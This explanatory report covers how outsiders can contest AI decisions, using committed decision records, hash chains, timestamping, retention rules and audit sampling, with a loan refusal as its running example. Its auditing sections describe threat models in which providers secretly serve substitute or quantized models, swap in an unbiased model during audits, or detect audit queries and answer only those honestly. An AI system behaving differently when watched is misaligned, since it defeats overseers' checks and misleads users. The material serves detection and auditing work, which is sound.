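# How an Outsider Can Dispute an AI Decision: Sampled Checks, Challenge Procedures and Limited Disclosure

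## What is a dispute over an AI decision, and what has to be settled?

A dispute over an AI decision begins when someone outside a company contests a result that the company's model produced, such as a refused loan, a low rank among job applicants, or an answer to a paid request that looks like the work of a cheaper model. Each result comes from an inference, which is one run of a trained model on an input. The outsider sees the output and perhaps a short explanation. The company, which has a stake in the outcome, holds nearly everything else that bears on the dispute, including the model's weights, the exact input, the settings, and the numbers computed along the way. A workable procedure needs both computer science's methods for checking a computation without trusting whoever ran it and law's much older methods for getting evidence that an opponent holds.

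Suppose a lender's model makes 100,000 decisions in a year, and one applicant, refused in March, objects. Such a setting is now ordinary. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The lender writes to the applicant that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) discusses almost the same letter and points out that it explains why the decision was made but leaves open whether it was correct. The applicant may fully understand the letter and still have no way to check any of it.

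### Four different complaints

"The decision was wrong" can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

She may suspect that the lender did not use the model it declared. Providers can have reasons to switch models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that could secretly substitute another model to save money. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider applies a biased model to its users and swaps in an unbiased one during an audit. A technical check can settle this complaint if the lender fixed the identity of the declared model beforehand.

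The lender may also have used the right model but run it wrongly. For example, a bug may have truncated her file, or the software may have compared her score with last year's cut-off. The remedy is to rerun the recorded model on the recorded input and compare the results. Of the four complaints, this is the best suited to a purely technical answer, although two correct runs of a large model can give slightly different results.

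The loan applicant's data may be wrong. Suppose the lender's file lists her debts as $42,000 when she owes $24,000. The declared model, run correctly on the wrong figure, rejects her application, and an exact re-run gives the same result. A technical check can establish which figure the lender used and that nobody has altered the file since, but somebody has to look at her bank statements to find out which figure is true. Re-running the model with $24,000 will then show whether the error affected the decision.

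Finally, she may accept all of the above and object to the rule itself as unlawful or unfair. Technical checks can settle only part of this objection. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of testing whether a credit score would have stayed the same had the applicant's gender been reversed. That property is precise and a program can check it, but a court, a regulator or a legislature has to decide whether it is the right property and whether a model that has it complies with discrimination law.

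It is important that the parties keep these complaints separate, because a lender can respond to a complaint about the rule itself with correct but irrelevant proof that it followed the rule.

### Who takes part, and in what order

The provider is the party that runs the model and holds the evidence, which here is the lender. If the lender had bought its scores from an outside firm, that firm would be the provider, and the lender would have to get the evidence from it. The affected person is the applicant. The challenger is whoever formally disputes her refusal, either the applicant herself or someone acting for her, such as a lawyer or a consumer group. An auditor is also an outsider, but checks a sample of the year's decisions rather than arguing a particular case. The adjudicator decides the dispute. Familiar examples are a court, a regulator or an arbitrator, but in some designs the adjudicator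 is a program or a committee of machine operators.

Auditors and challengers cannot replace one another. An auditor who picks 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions at random has a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking the challenger's. If the lender departed from its rule only in her case, the audit will most likely find nothing wrong. But as Kroll and colleagues note, someone who examines only her own case cannot see whether a rule disadvantages a group, because that appears only across many people. A system of individual complaints also deals poorly with departures from the rule that favour the person who would have to complain.

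The procedure starts before anyone objects. The lender publishes a fingerprint of its model and rules, and for each decision it stores a record: the model version, the input, the output, the context and the rules in force. It also publishes a fingerprint of these records when it makes the decisions, because a record written after a complaint arrives is weak evidence.

Then either an auditor draws a sample or a challenger names a decision, and the lender produces the record. Someone runs the model again on the recorded input. If the new output matches the old one within a tolerance (the difference that still counts as agreement), that largely settles complaints about a switched model or a faulty run, leaving the data and the rule in dispute. If it does not match, the parties have to find where the two computations diverge. The lender must disclose some information during this process, but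 seldom all of it to everyone. For example, the applicant might see her own file while only an expert under a duty of secrecy sees the model. Finally, the adjudicator decides, and if the applicant wins, the decision should be applied to her loan as well as recorded in the lender's log.

### Fingerprints, envelopes and trees

What this report has so far called a fingerprint rests on a hash function.

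A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a loan application or the full weights of a model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

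A commitment adds secrecy. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document that a third party keeps. To commit to a record, the lender appends a long random number r and publishes the hash of the result, H(record ‖ r), where ‖ means "followed by". The lender can later open the commitment by revealing the record and r, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), such a scheme must be binding, meaning that the lender cannot feasibly open the same commitment to two different records, and hiding, meaning that the commitment reveals nothing about the record inside.

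The random number keeps the loan record hidden even though its contents are easy to guess. Without it, a neighbour who knew the applicant's name, income and address could hash one version ending in "approved" and another ending in "refused", and see which matched the published value.

Publishing 100,000 separate commitments would be clumsy, so the lender can combine them in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each value is the hash of the two values below it. With four records, call their commitments A, B, C and D. The lender computes:

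- P = H(A ‖ B)
- Q = H(C ‖ D)
- R = H(P ‖ Q)

The lender publishes only R, the root. Suppose C is the commitment to the applicant's record. To open it, the lender gives her the record, its random number, and the two values D and P. She hashes the record with its random number to get C, hashes C with D to get Q, and hashes P with Q. If the result equals R, the lender committed to that record in that position. If the lender had changed her debts from $24,000 to $42,000 after publishing R, she would get a different C and therefore a different Q, and the final result would not match R. She learns nothing about the other three applicants, because D and P are hashes that hide what went into them.

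The method scales well. A tree over 100,000 records has 17 levels above the leaves, because 2 to the power 17 (131,072) is the first power of two that is large enough, so she needs only 17 neighbouring hashes, or 544 bytes. But the opening shows only that a record was in the tree, not that the declared model produced the output written in it.

A checker can connect the two by looking at the computation. A neural network works out its answer through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Each activation is a weighted sum of earlier ones, passed through a fixed function. Anchuri and colleagues call the list of these numbers the execution trace. The provider can commit to a trace with a Merkle tree, as it does with loan records, and then open a few entries for a checker, who recomputes them from the model's weights.

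One of two other ways to make the connection is a zero-knowledge proof. It lets the provider show a checker that a statement is true, for example that the committed model gives a particular score on a particular input, without revealing anything else. The provider can keep the model and the data private, but the proof requires much extra computation.

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement identifying the program that ran. The checker then has to trust the hardware and its maker instead of the provider.

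### Where the approach comes from

*Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, disputes the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would solve the problem of automated decisions. It argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. For a machine-learning system, the code shows the learning method but not the rule the system drew from its data. Full disclosure may also expose private data or help people game the rule. The paper's strongest point, at least for the applicant, is that a published rule does not prove that anyone applied it to her.

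Kroll and colleagues propose an alternative to transparency in which the decision-maker publishes a commitment to its decision policy before it knows whom the policy will affect. For each decision, it then publishes commitments to the input and the outcome, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed input, gives the committed outcome. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the decision-maker to reveal the policy and the input, and check them against the published commitments. They call this property procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker set the rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody.

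"Accountable Algorithms" applies the idea to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year. The lottery's software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would pick different winners, and reading the code could not confirm the original draw. In the paper's redesign, the State Department commits to the software and the applications, and derives all the random choices from one recorded starting value that it cannot control alone.

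The article acknowledges that the scheme has gaps. A lender can commit to meaningless data, or claim to have lost the values needed to open its commitment. Everyone will then see that it has misbehaved but not what it was hiding, and the adjudicator may have to assume the worst, as US courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The larger gap is that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a direct reply, that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues concede much of this when they distinguish procedural regularity from good policy. They and Kim disagree more about how much to expect from the tools than about what the tools prove.

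The approach also comes from cloud computing. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a weak client who gives the same computation to several powerful servers and wants the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. When the servers disagree, the client acts as referee without having to redo the whole computation. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs that the researchers tried on live cloud servers. An adjudicator in a loan dispute is much like that client. But unlike the servers, the applicant has neither the lender's model nor the machines to run it, so someone with access to both has to argue her side.

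### A system that joins the parts

No lender or employer appears to have put the whole sequence into use, but parts of it exist. Anthropic has open-sourced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of it as "intermediate progress".

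EigenAI, a service that runs open language models for paying customers, is the closest thing to a complete system. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A customer's signed request fixes the software, the type of graphics chip, the driver version and the random seed. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains hashes of both. For a set period, anyone can then start a light audit or file a full challenge. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen nodes repeat the run, and no penalty follows. A full challenge goes to a committee, whose members each repeat the run inside a trusted execution environment, the only place where the decryption key becomes available. They then vote on whether the new output matches the old one byte for byte. If two thirds vote yes, the answer stands. Otherwise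 the operator forfeits money it has deposited, and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

The design has a record, a sample, a challenge, a re-run, restricted disclosure and a verdict, but the service available to customers at its alpha launch had less. EigenCloud, which offers EigenAI, said then that the deposits could not yet be forfeited and that a verification interface would come later, and it advised against production use. Once the company had released its code, customers could check a result by repeating the run on their own hardware. EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview*, an undated documentation page, lists third-party verification as a target for general release. A later announcement, EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, calls EigenAI "live on mainnet" and describes the penalties in the present tense, but reports no case in which anyone used them.

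Even in full operation, EigenAI would settle only part of the applicant's dispute. Its customers write their own requests, so they know the input, but a lender assembles the input partly from files that the applicant may never have seen. If the input included a wrong debt figure, a committee that repeated the run would get the same output and miss the error.

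## What must be recorded when the decision is made?

Suppose the applicant who was refused in March complains in September. By then the lender has retrained its model and changed the cut-off, and the credit bureau has updated her file. If the lender kept only a copy of its letter, nobody can repeat the March decision. Running the current model on her current data would show only how the lender would decide in September. The lender could also reconstruct the March file after she complains, but she would have no way to tell whether it was accurate or had been made to suit the lender.

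Missing records also hurt honest providers. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, built a small question-answering pipeline and checked its answers by rerunning the steps. In an early version, the program that called the language model picked up settings from whatever machine it ran on, and the record did not include them. A challenger could easily have mistaken the result for fraud, because two honest runs on the same question differed by 0.95, almost as much as the 0.97 or so that typically separates answers to unrelated questions.

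### The fields of a decision record

| Field | What the lender stores for the March refusal | Later question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hashes of the model's weights and of the software around them | Did the lender use the model it declared? |
| Input | The figures that entered the model, including debts of $42,000 | Did the model work from the right facts? |
| Output | The score and the refusal | Does a re-run agree? |
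| Context | Random seed, the credit bureau's reply, other data fetched during the run | Can anyone repeat the run? |
| Rule | The cut-off in force and its version | Did that score call for a refusal? |
| Time | A date from a source outside the lender | Did the record exist before she complained? |
| Signature | The lender's digital signature over everything above | Can the lender disown the record? |

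A model's name is not enough to identify the version used. Alimoğlu's pipeline requested a model by the alias "sonnet" and recorded the exact identifier that the alias pointed to that day, but a provider can still change the weights behind an identifier. A hash of the weights would reveal the change, although only someone who has the weights can compute it. The software around the model also matters. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running language models, recommends hashing the prompt template because a change in formatting can alter the model's behaviour. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) would also record whether the service fell back to a different model from the one requested, and whether it cut the input short, including when it did not.

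The input field should hold what reached the model, which may differ from what the applicant wrote. If she wrote $24,000 and a clerk typed $42,000, a reviewer needs the typed figure to re-run the decision and the original form to find the mistake. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender whose system decides mechanically from typed-in items may keep only those items instead of the complete written application. Those items are enough to repeat the decision, but a reviewer can then find the typing error only if the applicant kept her own copy of the form.

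Context covers everything else the result depended on. If the model drew random numbers, the record must include the seed. If it asked a credit bureau for a report, the record must include the reply, because the bureau may answer differently next month. Alimoğlu's method feeds the recorded reply into the re-run in place of a live request, which makes the step repeatable but cannot show that the bureau sent that reply. EigenAI's design, as Alves and colleagues describe it, can bind outside documents and tool outputs into the customer's signed request through a Merkle root. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each call to an outside tool, with hashes of what went in and what came back. A receipt signed by the lender's own software proves only what the lender logged, whereas the lender could not forge a reply signed by the bureau.

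A prototype in Beshane's *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) hashes the rule's source text and runs the rule from those same bytes, so a caller cannot attach one rule's label to a decision made under another. The hash in Alimoğlu's record also covers the measure and tolerance that a later checker must use, the computing environment, and the period for which the data must stay available. Neither hash shows that the provider chose the rule before seeing the output, which Alimoğlu assumes but does not enforce. Kroll and colleagues' remedy is for the lender to publish a commitment to the rule before any applications arrive.

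A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It shows that the lender signed the record, but not that the record is accurate. Beshane's prototype, for instance, signs the model names and times that callers supply without verifying them. Even a full record does not guarantee an identical re-run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes that exact replay may also require a history of the other requests the machine was handling.

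### Chains, batches and outside clocks

Each record now needs a fixed place among the others. In a hash chain, the lender computes for record number i

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i),

so that every value depends on all the records before it. If the lender edits record 500, or swaps it with record 501, the stored values from that point on no longer match.

Whoever keeps the chain can edit a record and recompute every link after it, and nobody without an older copy will notice. Deleting the newest records is even easier, because the remaining links are all still correct.

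In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a logger for AI agents, which are models that act through other programs, and measured how much extra layers add to a hash chain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final entry. Merkle trees over batches of 100 events caught those too, because the root had already fixed the last entry when the batch closed. Each published value also includes the one before it, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

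Neither layer exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people. A lender could show one history to its regulator and another to the applicant. The researchers caught their ten forks only when they compared the batches with roots they had anchored outside the log, on a public blockchain.

Such an outside anchor also gives the record a date. The lender either sends a root to a timestamp authority, which signs it together with the time, or enters the root in a public log or blockchain. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), this can prove that an item existed in a particular form at or before that time. It stops the lender from writing a record in September and dating it March. But it doesn't show how much earlier the item existed, so a record with a March timestamp could describe a decision from January.

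Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a timestamp authority or a shared log cheaper and simpler than a public blockchain if the parties have agreed on one in advance, but see a case for the blockchain if they have not. A loan applicant makes no such agreement, but a regulator could choose an authority or log for her. In the EU, an authority has the further advantage that a "qualified" timestamp from an approved provider carries a legal presumption of integrity (Racioppi 2026, *Mandato*).

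Cost is hardly an obstacle to anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 at $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The lender makes about 274 decisions a day, so a batch of 100 would take almost nine hours to fill, and the lender could rewrite its contents until it closed. Anchoring every hour instead would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network.

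### No decision without a record

These measures protect records that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Omissions can be accidental. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an agent that requests approval for a $450 refund. The control system approves it and the agent pays, but the database crashes before saving the approval. After the restart, the chain still verifies even though the refund has no record.

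Shaw studied a system that saves each decision before it answers. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error, and software in strict mode then refuses to act. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected parts of the system in 13 ways. The log contained every decision that the requesting side had received. When Shaw changed the database to confirm writes before they reached the disk, crashes lost seven decisions across five runs, but every chain still passed verification.

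Saving first, by contrast, can leave decisions in the log that never took effect. In 287 cases, the log held a decision but no answer had reached the requester, and 4,548 other answers came too late to use. An auditor can therefore use an entry as evidence of what the system decided, but not as evidence that the decision took effect. In the loan example, the log would show that the model refused her in March, but the lender would need separate evidence that it sent the letter.

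Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and a single customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. That rate could be barely enough for a company with thousands of busy agents, but it would handle a year of the lender's decisions in less than half an hour.

Beshane's prototype shows the same trade-off to the person who asks. For each decision it returns a signed receipt with a commitment to the record, its sequence number, and a mark showing whether the record is durable, meaning the system has forced it onto the disk and it should survive a crash. The prototype handled 27,193 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't wait for the disk, and about 242 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds when it did. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records, the lender's annual total, took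 97 milliseconds.

Receipts also give some protection against deliberate omission, which Shaw's tests don't cover because they assume an honest operator. If an applicant's refusal letter carries a signed receipt and the lender's log has no matching record, she can prove that the record is missing. Together, the applicants' receipts serve as a log held outside the lender. But a receipt does not show that the model ran correctly, and if the lender never issues one, the applicant has nothing to compare with the log.

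### Logs that hold no personal data

A log that many people can inspect should not contain applicants' incomes. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry and store them elsewhere, leaving a hash of the contents and a few unencrypted details, such as the time, in the log. The full system took about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, or some 51 megabytes for the lender's year, not counting the encrypted files. Racioppi's Mandato replaces only the sensitive values in a log entry with commitments, but Racioppi has so far published only a plan for measuring the overhead.

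Even the length of an entry can reveal what it contains. In a hospital, for example, a long record may mean a scan. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) therefore gives every event the same number of fields, each a hash of the same length. Kao found that eight to twelve fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. These cover items such as the inputs, outputs, model version, rules and link to the rest of the log. A prototype produced about 35,000 signed items a second on one processor thread, and a million items take up a few gigabytes.

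Kao's basic construction does not require adding a random number to each field before hashing it. A lender would have to add one, because a field such as the output is easy to guess.

*AuditWeave* (2026) shows why recording time should be compared with the time a model needs to produce a score. Its hash-chained recording takes 93 times as long as adding plain entries to a list in memory, but one processor core still records about 44,600 events a second, so the recording time is negligible next to the model's.

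### How long to keep the data

A commitment fixes data but does not store it. If the lender publishes a root in March and deletes the files in April, the root remains valid but is useless to the applicant.

Alimoğlu's protocol deals with this by writing a retention period into the record. During that period, the provider must be able to produce the input, the output, the context, and the policy for comparing results, all of which a challenger needs to complete the check. The period starts when the commitment appears on the public ledger, so a provider that was offline does not publish commitments that have already expired. If the provider fails to serve data that match the committed hashes within the period, the check ends with the result "UNAVAILABLE", without a re-run.

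The result does not show whether the provider refused, the network failed, or the challenger made a mistake, because the protocol has no trustworthy record of when anyone asked or what arrived. Sending requests through a third party that logs them would supply part of that evidence. The law determines what an adjudicator may infer from a missing response. A provider that dislikes a result can also prevent the period from starting by dropping the commitment before it reaches the ledger.

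There is a clear case for keeping everything for a long time, because people discover errors late and a pattern that disadvantages a group may take years of decisions to show. Under the CFPB's rule, a US lender must keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and the stated reasons for 25 months after telling the consumer the outcome. The rule does not mention the model or its settings. From December 2, 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could have none from March by October.

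That exception for data protection reflects the case against keeping records. European law also requires data minimisation, which means holding no more personal data than is needed for the purpose. Few of the 100,000 applicants will ever object, but storing all their debts and incomes puts every one of them at risk. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing paid language-model services, uses short retention. The provider gives the customer a commitment with each answer, logs about a kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word), and may delete the log after a set time if the customer has not asked for an audit. This works for a customer who can judge the answer immediately, but it works poorly for a loan applicant, who may not learn for a year that the lender had her debts wrong.

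Encryption lets a lender delete personal data without breaking its log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that clears a record's encrypted contents but leaves its row in place, so the hash chain still verifies. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, however, the operator derives each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying a record's key doesn't make the record unreadable while the batch key survives. Successful erasure also ends the dispute, because nobody can read the record even though the log still proves that it existed at a given time.

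A lender does not have to keep every part of the record for the same length of time. It can store the model and the rule once per version, and they usually reveal far less about any one applicant than her file does. The lender could delete the file sooner, provided that an objection stops the deletion. Under the US rule, deletion stops only when the lender has notice of an official investigation, an enforcement proceeding or a lawsuit, so a letter of complaint in month 24 does not extend the period. The lender could also send the applicant the committed record, its random number and the neighbouring hashes along with the refusal. Even after the lender had deleted the file, she could then prove what it had contained, and would depend on the lender only for the model.

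## How many decisions must be checked, and who picks them?

Once the lender has committed to its records, an outsider could in principle check all 100,000 of them. Re-running a small scoring model that many times takes little computation, but other checks take much more work. Somebody may have to compare an input with an applicant's bank statements, and proving that a large language model computed one answer correctly can take hundreds of times as long as computing it. So an auditor usually checks a random sample, and must decide how large it should be and how to draw it so that the lender cannot influence which records are chosen.

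### The chance of finding a bad decision

Call a decision bad if a check would expose it, for example because a re-run of the declared model gives a different score. Suppose a share f of all decisions is bad. A decision picked at random is then fine with probability 1 − f. If the auditor picks n decisions with replacement, meaning that the same one can come up twice, all n are fine with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad decision is

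P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the lender's decisions are bad and the auditor checks 299, P = 1 − 0.99^299, which is just over 95%.

In practice nobody checks the same file twice. Suppose k of N decisions are bad and the auditor draws without replacement. The first decision is fine with probability (N − k)/N. The second is fine with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), because one good decision has left the pile, and so on. Multiplying the n fractions gives

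P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. With 1,000 bad decisions among 100,000 and 299 checks, this gives 95.07% instead of 95.05%. The difference matters only when the sample is a large part of the pile. If one decision in ten is bad and there are only ten, ten draws without replacement must find it, while ten draws with replacement find it 65% of the time.

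The total number of decisions usually has little effect on how many must be checked. If the lender made ten million decisions and 1% were bad, 299 random checks would still find at least one bad decision with 95% probability. Rarer bad decisions require a larger sample, roughly n = 3/f, where n is the number of checks and f is the fraction of decisions that are bad.

| Bad decisions among 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that the checks include one given applicant |
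|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 26% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

The last column shows why sampling, which tests the lender's general conduct, does little for the applicant who was refused in March. The 299 checks that have a 95% chance of exposing a lender with 1,000 bad decisions have only a 0.3% chance of including hers. If hers is the only bad decision, the auditor needs 95,000 checks for a 95% chance of reaching it, while a challenge that names her decision needs only one. A clean sample is also weak evidence that her refusal was sound. A lender with 1% or more bad decisions would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, but a lender that passed could still have made several hundred bad decisions, and hers could be among them.

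Auditors can check fewer decisions if they divide them into groups before sampling. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for sampling in audits of public companies, allows this when the division relates to what the auditor is looking for. Suppose all 1,000 bad decisions are wrongful refusals, and the lender refused 30,000 people. Then 3.3% of refusals are bad, so 89 checks of refusals are enough instead of 299 checks of all decisions, although they can't detect wrongful approvals. Auditors following the standard also project their sample results to all the decisions. Three bad decisions in a sample of 299 would suggest about 1,000 in the year, with a wide margin of error.

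Both formulas assume that a check always detects a bad decision. If it detects one only with probability d, the auditor has to replace f with f × d and needs a larger sample.

### Auditors who pose as customers

*IMMACULATE* audits paid language-model services with a check that misses most cheating of one kind, and compensates by running many checks. In its threat model, a provider trying to save or earn money may secretly run a smaller model, run the right model with less precise numbers (quantization), or bill for more tokens than it produced. The design assumes a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries, since rarer cheating would hardly pay. It also assumes that the auditor is honest and that the provider cannot tell the auditor's queries from anyone else's.

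The check uses logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token before it picks one. Before serving anyone, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model. For each query, it records the logits at every step and returns a commitment to them with the answer and the bill. The auditor sends a query like any customer and identifies itself only after receiving the answer, when it demands a proof. The provider has already committed to the logits by then, so it can no longer change them.

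The provider now runs the full-precision model on the same query. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and all later tokens depend on it, so the two runs could soon diverge. To prevent this, the second run uses the token that the first run chose at each step, so only the logits are left to compare. The researchers measure the distance between the two sets of logits at each step and call these distances the logit distance distribution. The auditor receives this distribution and a proof that it follows from the committed model and the committed logits, but doesn't see the model.

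In honest runs of Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of steps had a distance above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share rose to 1.7% when the researchers ran the model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and to 11% when they substituted the much smaller 8B version. These differences are easy to detect over thousands of answers. But a provider may cheat on only some queries, so the auditor has to judge each answer separately, and flags it if too many of its steps exceed a threshold. This rule caught 42% to 99% of the answers from substituted models, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from 8-bit versions.

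The calculation of the sample size takes a detection rate of 1%, slightly worse than the worst measurement. If the provider cheats on 10% of queries, one audited query exposes it with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. For a 95% chance of exposing it at least once, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000 queries.

If the provider substitutes a smaller model, which the rule catches at least 42% of the time, the same formula gives 70.

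The figure of 3,000 holds if a single flag is enough to reject the provider. The researchers estimate that the rule flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but at that rate an honest provider audited 3,000 times a day would still get a flag on about 3% of days. Their auditor therefore rejects the provider only at the fourth flag in a day. This makes a false rejection extremely unlikely, but it also cuts the chance of catching the cheat on a given day from 95% to about 35%. Over a month, the auditor would still almost certainly catch the cheat. The researchers extrapolated the false-flag rate from a statistical model fitted to a few thousand honest answers, none of which the rule had flagged.

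A provider might also try to commit to invented logits. *IMMACULATE* argues that the provider would gain nothing, because any low-compute procedure that produced logits closer to the full model's would be a better model to serve. This argument applies to a rational provider, which the paper defines as one that always serves the best model its budget allows.

Recording and committing the logits reduced the number of tokens served per second by 0.3% to 1.0%. The prototype computed the proofs in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, and each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer on graphics chips. Three thousand such proofs are negligible for a service with a billion queries a day, but for one with 100,000 they would take at least as long as 1.2 million answers, or twelve times the day's work. So the overhead is about 1% only for very large services.

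The assumed rate of cheating matters just as much. If a provider cheats on 1% of queries, the auditor needs 30,000 queries. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one. It looks for single answers that would be odd for the claimed model, because honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together.

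### Recognising the auditor

The method fails if the provider can pick out the auditor's queries and answer only those honestly. *IMMACULATE* assumes that the provider cannot do this, but does not test the assumption. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had already warned that a provider could detect unusual queries and send them to the genuine model, and *KBF* (2026) requires audit questions to resemble ordinary requests.

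Many audits use questions that a simple classifier can recognise. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier on common audit questions, such as asking a model who it is or for a random number. The classifier recognised 98% of them and mistook only 1% of real user requests for audits. At first it recognised none of the fill-in-the-blank factual questions of the kind that *KBF* uses, but given a single example, it recognised 40%.

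An auditor using *IMMACULATE* has an advantage here, because the evidence is in the logits and the question can be about anything. But the queries must still resemble real traffic in every respect that a provider could use to sort it. Tian studied resellers that send the first four turns of a conversation to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. In eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and the switch saved 52% to 61% of the bill. An auditor who sent such a reseller only single questions would get every answer from the advertised model, even with 3,000 queries a day.

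Tian's remedy is to audit the later turns of long conversations. The auditor sends the same conversation to the official model several times and checks whether the reseller's reply stands out among the official ones. In tests on two closed models, auditing four turns caught 81% of the sessions that used a substitute model and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest ones.

A larger sample can produce more false accusations when the auditor compares against the wrong reference. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited coding services that ran the advertised model but had changed permitted settings, such as turning off step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers compared the services with the default settings only, quadrupling the sample raised the false accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. When they accepted every permitted setting, the rate stayed below 4%. An auditor with a decision record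 avoids part of this problem, because the record lists the settings the provider says it used.

An auditor can pose as a customer to test a service that anyone can query. This would work badly with a lender, because the auditor would have to invent thousands of applicants with credit histories. The auditor can instead sample decisions the lender has already made. The lender can be allowed to know which decisions the auditor is checking, provided it locked all its records before anyone could know which ones would be chosen.

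### Drawing from committed records

Someone still has to draw the sample. If the lender draws it, the lender can leave out embarrassing files. If the auditor draws it, the applicant has to trust that the auditor and the lender did not collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol called NoCherry, in which neither the lender nor the auditor chooses the sample.

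The protocol relies on a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The one they use comes from a network of operators called the League of Entropy and publishes a number every three seconds. Nobody can predict the number unless enough of the operators collude, and anyone can verify it afterwards. In the loan example, the protocol would run as follows:

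1. **Commit.** The lender computes a commitment to each of its 100,000 records. It signs the list of commitments, the sampling rate and the number of the beacon's current round.
2. **Register.** The lender sends the signed list to several servers run by independent operators. Each server notes when the list arrived. It refuses the list if the random number that will pick the sample is already public or due within a second.
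3. **Wait.** The number that counts is the one published two rounds after the round named in the list, so it appears three to six seconds after the lender signs. Each server combines it with the hash of the list to work out which records the lender must open, and signs a receipt with the result.
4. **Open.** The lender opens the selected commitments. Anyone with the receipts can repeat the selection and compare each record with the list. A selected record that the lender does not open counts as failed.

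The lender has to name the round because its list reaches the servers at slightly different moments. In tests with three servers and no such rule, the servers disagreed in half of the trials about which random number applied when the arrival times were spread over 1.5 seconds. With the rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the right number. However, a list that arrives too late gets no draw, and the lender has to start again.

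The protocol can either draw a fixed number of records without replacement or select each record independently with a fixed probability p. With the second method, the chance of selecting at least one of k bad records is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This method suits a lender that commits to decisions as it makes them, because the lender doesn't need to know the year's total in advance.

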